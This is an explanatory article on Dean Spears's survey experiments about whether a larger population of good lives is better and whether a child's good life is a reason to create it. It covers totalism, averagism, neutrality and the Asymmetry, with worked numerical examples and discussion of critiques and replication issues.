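# Dean Spears's survey experiments on population size and average well-being

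## The rival views of population size and the survey method

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy and welfare economics that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live. Parents face such a choice when they consider another child, and governments face one, mostly without noticing, when they set climate, health or family policy. In *Making people happy or making happy people?*, the economist Dean Spears (2017) used questionnaires to put one of the field's central questions to ordinary people. He asked, in effect, whether a bigger population is better than a smaller one when everybody in both has a good life and nothing else differs. Many philosophers consider the extra lives irrelevant, but many respondents disagreed.

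### Spears and his two papers

Spears describes himself as an economic demographer and development economist. He teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, and much of his other work is about children's health in India. He has written two survey papers on population ethics, which are easy to confuse. One appeared in *Social Choice and Welfare* in June 2017 and concerns population size and average well-being. The other, *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, concerns one couple and one possible child. The IZA Institute of Labor Economics issued it as a discussion paper in August 2019, and *Economics and Philosophy* published it online in 2019 and in print in 2020, so "Spears 2019" and "Spears 2020" usually mean the same work. Although this paper was published later, Spears ran the first of its surveys in autumn 2014, more than two years before the 2017 paper came out.

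Spears also directs the Population Wellbeing Initiative, which the university's Population Research Center describes as a network of researchers in economics, demography and the evaluation of long-term social welfare. The Initiative has a famous donor. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Is Silently Turning Population Crisis Talk Into Action*, relaying a Bloomberg report, ties its establishment to a $10 million gift from the Musk Foundation in 2021. A gift of that date cannot have paid for either set of surveys, and the affiliations that Spears gave in the 2019 discussion paper do not include the Initiative, so it is most likely younger than both papers. (He does have a view of his own on the question. In *After the Spike*, a much later book that Austin Chronicle's *Dean Spears* profiles, he and the economist Michael Geruso defend the position that the quantity and the quality of lives both matter.)

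### Narveson's slogan

The title of the 2017 paper turns a slogan by the philosopher Jan Narveson into a question. In *Moral problems of population* (1973), Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, people have reason to promote the happiness of anyone who exists or is going to exist, but the happiness a person would have if she were created is no reason to create her.

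The argument behind the slogan appeared a few years earlier, in Narveson (1967). It holds that, for a utilitarian, the only morally relevant thing about an act is how it affects others. People who are never born do not exist, so a couple who decide against having a child deprive no one of a happy life. A miserable life is different, because a child born into one exists and suffers.

### The views and a worked example

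Suppose population A consists of ten people, each with a lifetime well-being of 8. Population B consists of the same ten people, still at 8, and two more at 7. The numbers measure how good a whole life is for the person who lives it, and a life above zero is worth living. The two extra people therefore have good lives, and adding them leaves the first ten no worse off. Is B better than A?

In *Population axiology*, a 2017 survey of the field, Greaves sets out the main answers as formulas. Here, *u* stands for a person's well-being and *n* for the number of people.

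According to totalism, a population is better the greater its total well-being, while averagism compares populations by well-being per person, the total divided by population size *n*. Critical-level views are a variant of totalism that subtracts a fixed amount *c*, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding up. On these views, adding a life improves the world only if that life's well-being is above *c*, and adding a life between zero and *c* makes the world worse even though that life is worth living.

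| View | Value of a population | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | sum of *u* | 80 | 94 | B |
| Averagism | (sum of *u*) / *n* | 8 | 7.83 | A |
| Critical level of 4 | sum of (*u* − 4) | 40 | 46 | B |
| Critical level of 7.5 | sum of (*u* − 7.5) | 5 | 4 | A |
| Intuition of neutrality | no formula | – | – | neither |

Variable-value theories are a compromise. They multiply average well-being by a function of the number of people, *n*, that rises but gradually flattens out. If that function is *n*/(*n* + 10), B scores about 4.27 and A scores 4. But if each person in the example stood for a billion people, the function would be almost flat, and A would score higher because its average is higher.

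The philosopher John Broome named the idea behind Narveson's slogan the intuition of neutrality, which holds that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) calls it our most common intuition. It applies to a wide range of well-being levels, so "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good". If it did, adding two people at 7 would give a world exactly as good as A, and so would adding the same two people at 5. The two larger worlds would then be equally good, which is plainly false, since two people are better off in the first and nobody is worse off. A defender of neutrality therefore has to hold that A and B are not comparable, or find another reading of "neither better nor worse". Broome finds the intuition attractive but ultimately rejects it.

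The Asymmetry is a related view, but it concerns reasons for action, while the other views concern which outcome is better. It is the view that a child's bad life would be a reason not to create the child, while a good life would be no reason to create the child. Jeff McMahan named it in 1981, in a version that allows a relatively weak reason to create a child who would have a good life. Later philosophers have mostly discussed the stricter version, which allows no such reason and which Frick (2014) defends in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. It is contentious whether someone who thinks B better than A must also accept that somebody has a reason to create the two extra people. Greaves thinks that some moral reason presumably does follow, but that it may be a slight one that other considerations easily override, and that it need not amount to an obligation to have children.

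Totalism leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, however good the lives in it, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. For example, ten people with a well-being of 8 have a total of 80, while 8,001 people with a well-being of 0.01 have a total of 80.01, so totalism ranks the second population higher.

Averagism avoids this but has an implication that is at least as bad. Adding one person whose life is full of suffering, at −1, to A lowers the average to 7.18, while adding fifty people at 7 lowers it to 7.17, so averagism implies that it is better to add the sufferer. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Critical-level views imply it too. With *c* at 7.5, adding twenty people at 7 lowers the world's value by 10, while adding the one sufferer lowers it by only 8.5. Lowering the critical level makes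 such cases less shocking but brings back a near copy of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which enormous numbers of people live just above the critical level.

Theorists have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all the conditions on any one of several short lists, even though each condition looks compelling on its own. Greaves concludes that choosing a theory seems to come down to choosing which intuition one least minds giving up.

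### What hangs on the choice

Climate economics is the usual test case. In a 2017 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, including Spears, used DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, to compute the best path of emissions cuts under two goals. One was to maximize the discounted total of well-being. The other was to maximize the sum of each period's discounted average well-being, regardless of population size. Replacing the United Nations' low population projection with its high one raised the 2025 social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, by 85% under the total goal and by 5% under the average goal. Climate change hurts more people in a larger population, and only the total goal takes their number into account. Whether slower population growth would improve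 well-being overall, and not merely make emissions cuts cheaper, also depended on the goal.

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that people have overstated the practical importance of population ethics. Politics limits how fast emissions can fall, and every plausible theory recommends cutting them about as fast as those limits allow, so climate policy does not depend on settling which theory is right. Population policy could not reduce emissions much in time. Even if birth and death rates jumped to replacement levels at once, which no government could bring about, the world would have about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion, and emissions would be only about 10% lower.

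That argument seems strongest for climate, where the theories disagree only about options that aren't feasible. Broome's example of road safety is harder to dismiss. When a safer road prevents an early death, most of the resulting well-being belongs to descendants who would otherwise never have lived. Economists routinely leave out all of the descendants' well-being when they value safety measures. If extra good lives make the world better, those valuations may be very inaccurate.

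### Asking people

Scovronick and colleagues had to assume their two goals, as is normal in welfare economics. Manski observes in *What is the general welfare* that economists have had to hypothesise what a society values because they could not draw it transparently from the society itself. Philosophers rely on intuitions that they take most people to share, but introspection by a handful of philosophers will not establish what most people think. McMahan wrote that the Asymmetry accords with common sense. Broome, discussing a couple who stay childless because they prefer it, thinks most of us see no positive reason for them to have a child, however good its life would be. Yet Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, reports that he does not have the neutrality intuition, and thinks that creating someone with a wonderful life does something very significant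 for that person.

Empirical social choice uses questionnaires to study which principles of social evaluation people accept. Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel established the approach in 1984, when they asked respondents to divide some grapefruit and avocados justly between two people. Most respondents found a particular division just when the figures they were given represented nutritional needs, but far fewer did when the same figures represented tastes.

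Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert reviewed the work that followed, and Spears takes two rules of method from them. The first is not to pay respondents for giving one answer instead of another. Experimental economists pay for choices because they want to predict behaviour, whereas here the researcher wants a judgment about what is right. The second is to tell specific stories with some connection to real life and ask for an opinion, without mentioning abstract axioms. A respondent who has never heard of averagism can still choose between a policy that leads to more people and one that leads to a somewhat better life for each person.

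Random variation makes such a questionnaire an experiment. Suppose a researcher randomly splits the respondents into two halves and gives both the same pair of policies, except that the first policy leads to a population of 10 million in one version and 12 million in the other, at the same standard of living. Because chance decides who reads which version, a clear gap between the halves in support for the first policy must come from the number. Respondents who judge by total well-being have a reason to answer differently when only the number grows, but those who judge by the average or are neutral about extra lives do not. Researchers can also randomise the order of questions, as Spears did in the Asymmetry surveys, so that one question does not affect answers to the next in the same way for every respondent.

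A gap of this kind would be evidence against the claim that everyone is neutral. It would not show that the respondents are totalists, because a moderate critical level or a variable-value theory can predict the same shift, and the average can shift even if many respondents do not. Respondents may also read different things into a larger population. Some will picture crowded cities, whatever the instructions say, and others a livelier country. As Broome points out, a new person can be good or bad for the people already here, apart from whether the goodness of her own life counts.

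Some arguments hold that a theory must respect an intuition because nearly everyone has it. Surveys provide evidence about whether nearly everyone does, though a popular principle can still be false. Melinda Roberts, one of the Asymmetry's leading defenders, accepts that this factual premise matters. In a passage that Spears quotes, she grants that further efforts to defend the Asymmetry make no sense if we do not find it highly intuitive.

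## Choosing between more people and a higher average

In some studies in the 2017 paper, Spears asked participants to choose between policies, and in others he asked them to rank populations from better to worse. In the policy choices, the option with more people also had a lower average income. The rankings included pairs of populations that differed only in size.

### Size against income

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues review Spears's studies in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) before reporting their own experiments. In Spears's first three studies, participants chose between a smaller population with a higher average income and a larger population with a lower one. If more income makes a life better, a strict averagist should always choose the smaller population. Anyone who chooses the larger one is accepting a lower average in exchange for something else, most likely the extra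 lives. Choosing the smaller population is much less informative, because a totalist would also choose it if they thought the difference in income mattered a lot to how well people live.

The most informative result comes from changing only the size of an option's population. Spears found that increasing it made participants more likely, on average, to choose that option. Averagism and neutrality do not predict this shift.

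The size of such a shift depends on more than how many participants care about population size, though. Suppose the smaller population has 10 million people with a well-being of 8 and everyone in the larger one has a well-being of 7 (invented figures). A totalist prefers the larger population once it has more than 80/7, or about 11.4, million people, so raising its size from 11 to 12 million would change this person's answer. Another totalist may think that the lower income brings well-being down to 6, and would switch only above 13.3 million. A third may think that it brings well-being down only to 7.5, and would already choose the larger population at 11 million. All three care about population size equally, but the increase changes only the first one's answer. The average shift is the share of participants whose switching point lies between the two sizes, minus the share who turn against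 the larger population when its size is raised. A small shift could therefore come from a sample in which nearly everyone cares about size, and even a clear shift does not show that most people do.

Caviola and colleagues conclude that participants valued both a larger population and a higher average income, which they take to suggest a focus on both total and average welfare. The finding is fair, but a pure totalist would also value both, because total well-being is the number of people multiplied by the average. The rate of exchange would distinguish a totalist from someone who gives the average additional weight. If average well-being falls by 10%, a totalist wants at least 11.1% more people to compensate, and someone who also cares about the average for its own sake wants more than that. This threshold does not apply directly to Spears's participants, who were trading people against income,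 because a 10% cut in income is not a 10% cut in well-being.

Spears concludes that many of his participants, but not all, thought that having more people with good lives could be better if average well-being fell only slightly or not at all. That counts against strict averagism and neutrality as descriptions of those participants, but it leaves open whether anybody would accept a large fall in the average. Answers varied from person to person and depended on the question's numbers and qualitative features, so no single percentage can represent public support for larger populations.

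Framing the choice as one between policies brings in more than which outcome is better. People can think one state of the world is better than another without thinking that anyone is required, or even permitted, to bring it about, as Caviola and colleagues note when explaining what their own experiments measure. Someone asked to choose a policy may also feel that a government owes more to its present citizens than to possible future ones.

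Whether that loyalty matters depends on how the average falls. When two people at 7 join ten people at 8, the average falls to 7.83, but nobody who was already there loses anything. A population of twelve in which everyone is at 7.83 has the same average and the same total, but the original ten are slightly worse off. Totalists and averagists have no reason to distinguish these two populations. A believer in neutrality does, because only the second makes existing people worse off. A participant who pictures existing citizens getting poorer might therefore reject the larger population out of concern for them, whatever he or she thinks about the extra lives.

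### Income, well-being and the zero point

Caviola and colleagues see the difference between income and happiness as the main limitation of the income studies. It is unclear how happy or unhappy participants thought people at each income level were. This matters because, for a totalist, which population is better can depend on where a life starts to be worth living.

Ten people at a well-being level of 8 have a total of 80, and 12 people at 7 have a total of 84, so the larger population is better according to totalism. These totals are correct only if a life becomes worth living at zero on the scale. If a participant thinks that life becomes worth living only at 4, each person in the first population is 4 units above that point and each person in the second is 3 units above it. The totals are then 40 and 36, and the smaller population is better. The ranking reverses when the zero point passes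 2, where both totals are 60.

The same thing happens with income. Imagine 10 million people who each earn $20,000 a year and 12 million who each earn $16,000. The smaller population has the higher total income, $200 billion against $192 billion. But an extra dollar normally benefits a rich person less than a poor one, and economists often model this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If life becomes worth living at $1,000 a year, well-being per person is ln(20), about 3.00, in the smaller population and ln(16), about 2.77, in the larger. The totals are 30.0 million and 33.3 million, so a totalist chooses the larger population. If life becomes worth living at $10,000 a year, well-being per person is about 0.69 in the smaller population and 0.47 in the larger. The totals are then 6.9 million and 5.6 million, so a totalist chooses the smaller population.

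A preference for fewer people can therefore be totalist, as Spears mentions in the paper. It is less clear how often participants reasoned this way, though it seems quite possible in the income studies, since a participant in a rich country might think of a low income as a wretched life.

In an older experiment, which Caviola and colleagues also review, Starmans and Bloom (2015) used a happiness scale from 1 ("very sad") to 5 ("very happy"). The vast majority of their participants preferred one person at level 5 to fifteen people at level 1. Whether this preference conflicts with totalism depends on where the scale's zero point is. If the scale numbers are simply added up, the totals are 5 and 15, and the participants appear firmly opposed to totalism. But it is natural to think that a very sad life is worse than nothing. If the middle of the scale is zero, the happy person counts for +2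 and the fifteen sad people for −30, so totalists and averagists both agree with the majority.

Raising the zero point has the same arithmetic effect as raising the critical level, but a totalist with a high zero point thinks lives below it are not worth living, while someone with a high critical level can think they are. A researcher can't distinguish these two people by their survey answers without fixing what zero means. Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, estimate that 54.4% of their British participants had a critical level above zero and 45.6% had one at zero. Zero on their scale was the worst health a participant could imagine. A totalist who thinks life in nearly the worst imaginable health is not worth living would also be counted as having a critical level above zero.

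None of this undermines the result from varying the population size. A totalist who believes that people in the larger population have lives below zero has even more reason to reject that population when it is made larger. An average shift towards it therefore suggests that enough participants thought the additional lives were worth adding.

### Ranking six populations

In another study, Spears described quality of life directly instead of using income. Participants ranked six populations, with ties allowed. Three had 10 billion people and three had "many more", and at each size there was one population with bad lives, one with good lives and one with excellent lives. The rankings therefore show whether a participant placed the larger population above, below or level with the smaller one at each quality of life.

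| Quality of lives | Totalism | Averagism | Intuition of neutrality | Participants' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | more people is better | equally good | neither better nor worse | 46% ranked more people higher |
| Good | more people is better | equally good | neither better nor worse | 35% ranked more people higher |
| Bad | fewer people is better | equally good | no verdict | 69% ranked fewer people higher |

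In addition, 12% of participants were indifferent between smaller and larger populations with the same quality of life.

Neutrality applies only to good lives. People who hold it usually also think that adding a bad life makes the world worse, so they would give the same answer as totalists in the bottom row. In the other two rows, they can only approximate their view by ranking the two populations as equal, because "neither better nor worse" is different from "equally good", as Broome's argument showed. Still, the 46% of participants who ranked the larger excellent population strictly above the smaller one were not neutral about those extra lives. Neutrality can hardly be an intuition that nearly everybody shares if close to half of a sample reject it in the easiest case, where the lives are excellent and no one's quality of life is lower.

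Averagism fits participants' judgments less well. It implies that a world with many more people leading bad lives is no worse than a world with 10 billion people leading such lives, but 69% of participants disagreed.

Caviola and colleagues conclude that the responses were not consistently in line with either totalism or averagism. This is clearly right for the sample as a whole, since totalists would have produced 100% in all three rows and averagists would have been indifferent throughout. But the percentages do not establish that individual participants were inconsistent.

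Spears's percentages could all come from a group in which most people consistently apply a standard theory. In a hypothetical group of 100 participants, 58 do so: 35 are totalists, 12 are averagists, and 11 have a critical level between a good life and an excellent one, so they welcome more excellent lives but not more good ones. Another 23 always prefer fewer people, whatever the quality of their lives, and the remaining 19 prefer fewer good or excellent lives but do not prefer fewer bad ones. In this group, 46 people (35 + 11) prefer the larger population when lives are excellent, 35 prefer the larger population when lives are good, and 69 (35 + 11 + 23) prefer the smaller population when lives are bad, which matches Spears's results.

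The real participants may not have divided in this way, since the same percentages could come from a sample with no consistent totalists. Still, if good lives are above zero, at most 35% of participants gave the totalist answer in all three rows, because only 35% gave it for good lives. At least 11% preferred the larger population when lives were excellent but not when they were merely good. Plain totalism cannot explain that pattern unless a good life is not worth living, but a critical level or carelessness could.

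The zero point is much less help here than in the income studies. A participant may well suspect that people on a low income have miserable lives, but it would be odd to think so of people whom the question describes as living good lives. The 65% who did not rank more good lives higher mostly need another explanation. (The zero point could explain some of the answers about bad lives, since a life can be bad by ordinary standards and still be worth living. A totalist who understood "bad" in that way would favour more of those lives.)

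### "Many more" people and fears of overpopulation

Caviola and colleagues object that Spears did not specify how many people "many more" meant or how much better an excellent life is than a good one. As a result, a strict totalist and a strict averagist may sometimes give the same answer. The objection is strongest for comparisons across levels of quality, such as 10 billion excellent lives against many more good ones. If an excellent life is worth 8 and a good life 5, the larger population has the higher total only if it exceeds 16 billion. A totalist would therefore agree with the averagist that the smaller population is better if they took "many more" to mean 12 billion, but not if they took it to mean 20 billion.

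This objection is weaker against the comparisons in the table. When the quality of life is the same, a totalist gives the same answer for any number above 10 billion, and an averagist is indifferent. The missing number could still affect how strongly people feel, but the ranking did not measure strength of preference. Caviola and colleagues count this as a further limitation.

People are also bad at responding to large quantities. In a 1992 study, Desvousges and colleagues found that people would pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, and Caviola and colleagues suggest that it may weaken preferences for larger populations over smaller ones. People can also focus on proportions at the expense of totals. Participants in a 2006 study by Bartels preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, although the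 second option saves five more lives. That preference became weaker when people reflected on it. A similar habit might lead someone to judge a population by its average without accepting averagism as a principle. Both tendencies would make participants look less totalist than their considered views are.

Overpopulation is the more serious problem, because some of Spears's participants expressed concern about it in their comments, and Caviola and colleagues think this concern probably distorted the results. The world had about 7.8 billion people in 2020, so even the smaller populations in the ranking were larger than any that the participants had lived in, and "many more" than 10 billion can make people think of hunger and deforestation. Strictly speaking, participants should ignore any effect of crowding on the people in the population, because a life ruined by crowding is not a good life,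 but that is a lot to ask of someone filling in a questionnaire. Even a participant who accepted that everyone's life was good could object to what so many people would do to other species.

A worry of this kind pushes every answer towards fewer people. Preferring fewer people is the totalist answer for bad lives but the opposite of it for good and excellent lives. The 23 imaginary participants who always prefer fewer people are therefore included in the 69% in the bottom row but not in the 46% and 35% above it. Caviola and colleagues observe that responses were closer to totalism for bad lives than for good ones. This might be because people give suffering more weight than happiness, but fear of overpopulation would create the same gap among people who weigh the two equally.

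The figures of 46% and 35% therefore also probably understate how many participants would favour more people with excellent or good lives if they could ignore crowding. In the income studies, participants on average favoured an option more as its population grew, even though any fear of overpopulation would have pushed them the other way.

### Men and women

The women in Spears's studies preferred smaller populations more strongly than the men did, according to a reader's comment on *The Long-Term Future: An Attitude Survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post's survey had found that many people prefer smaller populations, and the reader said Spears's results were similar. The reader had learned of those results from a literature review by David Althaus, one of Caviola's co-authors.

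The difference has several possible explanations. Women might have a higher standard for what makes a population worth having. In one of the experiments by Caviola and colleagues, women thought on average that happiness had to make up 78% of a world, or of the lives in it, for the world to be better than nothing, while men put the figure at 72%. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant in the next experiment. In Spears's income studies, a higher standard would be a reason to prefer the smaller, richer population. Women may also be more worried about crowding, or think more readily of who would have to bear and raise the additional children. Spears could randomise the size of a population but not the sex of a participant, so his experiments can't show why men and women differed. Because of the gap, the share of people who favour a larger population will depend partly on how many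 women are in the sample.

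## Whether a child's good life is a reason to have the child

In his other paper, Spears tested the Asymmetry, the view that a bad life is a reason not to create a child but a good life is no reason to create one. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, still calls this the common-sense view. Spears knew of no earlier study that had checked whether it is.

### A couple with two children

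In autumn 2014, Spears recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, for Study 1a, a five-minute survey. Participants read about a happy couple with two children who had not decided whether to conceive a third and saw reasons on both sides. They then marked each of seven possible facts, shown in random order, as an ethical reason for having the child, an ethical reason against, or ethically irrelevant. Spears analysed only two: that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and that the child would have an especially bad one, not worth living. The other five, such as the child being especially good at sports, were included to help participants with an unusual kind of question.

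The instructions said that a fact could count for or against having the child without settling the matter, which suits a view about reasons.

In Study 1b, Spears gave the same story to different people but kept only the two facts about quality of life. Participants rated each fact on a nine-point scale from very strongly against having the child to very strongly in favour. Spears counted any rating other than the midpoint as "relevant".

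| Which life is morally relevant? | Study 1a (232 people) | Study 1b (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the good and the bad life (symmetric answer) | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the bad life (the Asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Only the good life | 4.7% | 3.2% |

Spears calls the symmetric answer "utilitarian", using the word broadly enough to include averagism, variable-value theories and some forms of egalitarianism. He also says that the Asymmetry was statistically indistinguishable from the view that neither life matters. That is true of Study 1a, where 29 people chose the Asymmetry and 20 chose the other view. But across both studies the totals were 57 and 33, and a gap that large would arise only about 1.5% of the time if the two answers were equally common. The Asymmetry was a minority view among these participants, but some of them probably did hold it.

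The percentages leave out the 10.1% of people who finished the survey but gave a perverse answer, such as that a good life was a reason not to have the child. Spears assumed that they weren't paying attention. Including them would lower the symmetric share in Study 1a to about 67%, but leaving them out probably doesn't hide much support for the Asymmetry. Someone who clicks at random in Study 1a has five chances in nine of giving a perverse answer and one chance in nine of landing in each row of the table. If everyone excluded was clicking at random, random clicks also make up about 2 percentage points of each row, which is nearly half of the last row but only a small part of the first.

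Women in Study 1a gave the symmetric answer less often than men (67% against 84%) and the Asymmetry more often (17% against 7%), a sex difference similar to the one in the 2017 paper. Spears suggests that men may underestimate the burdens of bearing and raising children, and that abortion politics may have influenced some answers. The survey did not, however, ask anyone to weigh those burdens or judge policy.

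On average, participants in Study 1b rated the bad life further from the midpoint than the good one. This fits McMahan's original, weaker version of the Asymmetry. But participants may just have thought that a life full of pain is further below zero than a joyful life is above it.

### Lives from 0 to 10

Some people in Study 1a may have taken "a good life" to mean only "not a bad life". To rule this out, Spears ran Study 2 in early 2015 with a ladder on which 0 is the worst possible life and 10 the best. Participants first practised by placing themselves on the ladder, then the average American, a very poor person in a developing country, and a financially secure American with a fulfilling career and a healthy family. Each participant then read that the couple's child would certainly have a life at a randomly chosen step, and marked this fact as counting for having the child, counting against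 it, or irrelevant.

Among all 426 participants, each step up the ladder raised the share who said the child's quality of life counted in favour by 5.4 percentage points and lowered the share who said it counted against by 8.6 points. The slopes were slightly steeper, at 6.0 and 9.5 points, among the 239 people who correctly recalled at the end which step they had seen and that the woman was not pregnant. The fitted lines for the full sample cross at about step 5.4, just above the middle of the ladder.

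Participants who saw a good life at steps 8 to 10 were also significantly more likely than those who saw one at step 6 or 7 to count it as a reason to have the child. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry has no reason to distinguish a 9 from a 7, provided both lives are worth living.

Even so, a much smaller share of participants counted a good life in favour of having the child in this study than in the first two. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, points out that, going by Spears's graphs, only about 47% did so even at step 10. This figure is imprecise because the 426 participants were spread over eleven steps, with only about 39 at each. The fitted line, which uses everyone's answers, gives 53%. Both figures are far below the 78% or 79% who counted an especially good life in favour in Studies 1a and 1b.

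Part of the drop also appeared for bad lives. On the fitted line, 75% of participants counted the worst possible life against having the child, compared with 87% and 90% for the bad life in the earlier studies. The wording may be responsible, because the "irrelevant" option in Study 2 added that the fact might still matter to the couple for reasons unrelated to morality. This makes the option easier to choose for someone who cares about the child's happiness but doesn't see it as a moral issue. Participants in the earlier studies also judged both a good and a bad life, and may have wanted their answers to match.

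However, support for counting a good life in favour of having the child fell more than support for counting a bad life against it. The steps were randomly assigned, so the people at each step should hold similar views. If 75% think the worst life counts against having the child and 53% think the best life counts in favour, at least 22% must think only the worst life counts. So the true share who accept the Asymmetry may well be higher than the 12.5% and 15.1% in the table.

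### Reflection and the order of the questions

Spears also argues that people are less drawn to the Asymmetry when they think carefully. He relies on the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that some moral judgments come from fast, automatic and largely emotional processes and others from slow, deliberate reasoning. To measure deliberation, he used the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

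In Study 1a, half the participants judged the good life first and half judged the bad life first. Spears expected those who saw the bad life first to compare the two and notice that a good life should matter too. Of that group, 79.5% gave the symmetric answer, compared with 67.6% of those who saw the good life first, a statistically significant difference of 12 points.

His figures imply that as symmetric answers fell, two other answers became more common. The share choosing the Asymmetry rose from about 10% to 15%, which is not a statistically significant increase. The share answering that only the good life matters rose from under 2% to nearly 9%, which a hidden attraction to the Asymmetry can't explain.

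The order mattered mainly to people with low CRT scores. Spears reads this as a sign that some people are drawn to the Asymmetry but give it up on reflection. His regression for Study 1a makes that reading hard to accept. Its coefficients give the following percentage-point differences in the share of symmetric answers, compared with people who solved no CRT problems and saw the bad life first.

| CRT problems solved | Bad life first | Good life first |
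|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −27 |
| All three | −21 | −22 |

High scorers on the CRT gave the symmetric answer about as rarely as low scorers who saw the good life first, whichever life the high scorers saw first. If reflection led people to the symmetric answer, high scorers should have given it often in both orders. When the bad life came first, each additional correct answer on the CRT went with 6.9 points fewer symmetric answers, a statistically significant result. Spears (2022) writes in *Reply to Aaron* that participants who solved the tricky arithmetic problems were more likely to reject the Asymmetry, but this was not the case in Study 1a.

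The other two studies give his hypothesis a little support. In Study 1b, the order of the questions clearly affected how much more weight people gave to the bad life, and the effect was again larger among low scorers. But chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between low and high scorers 7.5% of the time (p = 0.075), and researchers usually want less than 5%.

In Study 2, Spears tried to make half the participants think more carefully by giving them the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) just before the question about the child. Their support for having the child rose more steeply with the quality of its life than the other participants' support did (p = 0.077). Spears notes that his theory predicted the direction of this effect, and a one-sided test would halve the p-value.

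He borrowed the method from Paxton, Ungar and Greene, who reported in 2012 that people were more willing to accept killing one person to save several if they had just taken the CRT. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this finding, both of which failed. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, a student project by Pereira (2024), reports average ratings on a seven-point scale of acceptability. In the original study, people who took the CRT first averaged 3.77, and the others averaged 3.25. In a 2019 repeat, the averages were 3.54 and 3.66. The original team found the effect again in 2014, using a different dilemma.

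CRT scores are also hard to interpret. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found that 44% of a large community sample had already seen the test or a similar one. Those people scored higher and were also younger, better educated and more likely to be childless, which could affect their views about a third child. Even a genuine tendency to reflect may not make people more utilitarian. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, report that reflective people more often call a utilitarian sacrifice permissible but are no more likely to recommend it, apparently because they are more lenient about moral violations in general.

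Spears may still be right about population ethics in particular. Caviola and colleagues later found that people more strongly preferred the population with the better total when prompted to reflect. But Spears's own experiments are only weak evidence that reflection undermines the Asymmetry.

### Greene's principle

If reflection did weaken the Asymmetry, that would be a fact about psychology. Spears acknowledges, citing the philosopher Regina Rini, that drawing an ethical conclusion from it would require a further moral premise. He considers one from Greene, who argues that automatic judgments work well only when trial and error has shaped them, through evolution, culture or personal experience. Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if we have too little experience of these kinds with it, and thinks it would be a miracle if our instincts about such problems were reliable. He concludes that we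 should rely more on deliberate reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar.

Spears argues that population ethics is unfamiliar in this sense, because policies that noticeably change the size of the human population or the probability of human extinction are new. So if the Asymmetry is an automatic reaction, and people who reject it do so after deliberating, Greene's principle is a reason to side with them. Spears presents this as a possible implication and says it would need much more evidence.

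The difficulty is that Spears's participants were judging whether a couple should have a third child, which is one of the most familiar moral decisions, and not population policy. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, argues that Greene's distinction between familiar and unfamiliar problems is too unclear to use. Greene counts learning to drive as unfamiliar, but a learner relies on inherited abilities such as judging distance and has usually spent years riding in cars. Almost every decision mixes old and new elements, and Greene does not say how much must be new for a decision to count as unfamiliar.

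Spears could answer that people have experience only with children who exist. Nobody finds out what life would have been like for a happy child who was never born, so trial and error can't have trained our intuitions about whether creating such a child matters. This is a good answer, but it casts just as much doubt on a quick intuition that we do have a reason to create happy children.

### Aaron's objections and Study 3

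In a reply published online in October 2022, Aaron argues that many of the three-quarters of participants who gave the symmetric answer could have accepted the Asymmetry. They may have ticked "in favour" for a reason other than the value of the child's life to the child. The reply does not address the claims about reflection.

For instance, a happy child would probably bring joy to its parents and siblings. Spears had tested whether this explained the result in Study 3, which repeated Study 2 in January 2018 with 264 new participants and without the CRT. Half of them read an added statement that the parents, their other children and everyone else except the new child would be just as well off whether or not the couple had the baby. The statement made no detectable difference. Without it, each step up the ladder added 5.4 points to the share who counted the life in favour, compared with 5.8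 points with it. Given the margin of error, the statement could still have cut the increase per step by about half, so the family's joy may explain part of the result but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

Aaron replies that participants might still think the couple has a reason to have the child if the parents wrongly expect it to bring the family joy, just as a doctor who wrongly believes a drug will work may seem to have a reason to prescribe it. That is possible, but participants would have to assume the couple is making a mistake that the survey never mentions. A better point is that Spears tested the statement only with the ladder, not with the questions in Studies 1a and 1b, where support for creating happy children was highest.

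News that the child would be very happy can also count because it removes a worry. The couple may be hesitating because they fear that the child would be seriously ill or unhappy. A participant who accepts the Asymmetry would then not want to call the news irrelevant, which leaves "in favour" as the only sensible answer. This could have considerably inflated the symmetric share in Studies 1a and 1b.

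The risk of a life not worth living is a less convincing explanation of Study 2, where the child was certain to have a life at the given step. A guaranteed 7 and a guaranteed 9 both rule out such a life, but more people counted the 9 as a reason to have the child. Parents might also worry that a less happy child would be harder on the rest of the family, but the statement in Study 3 covers that.

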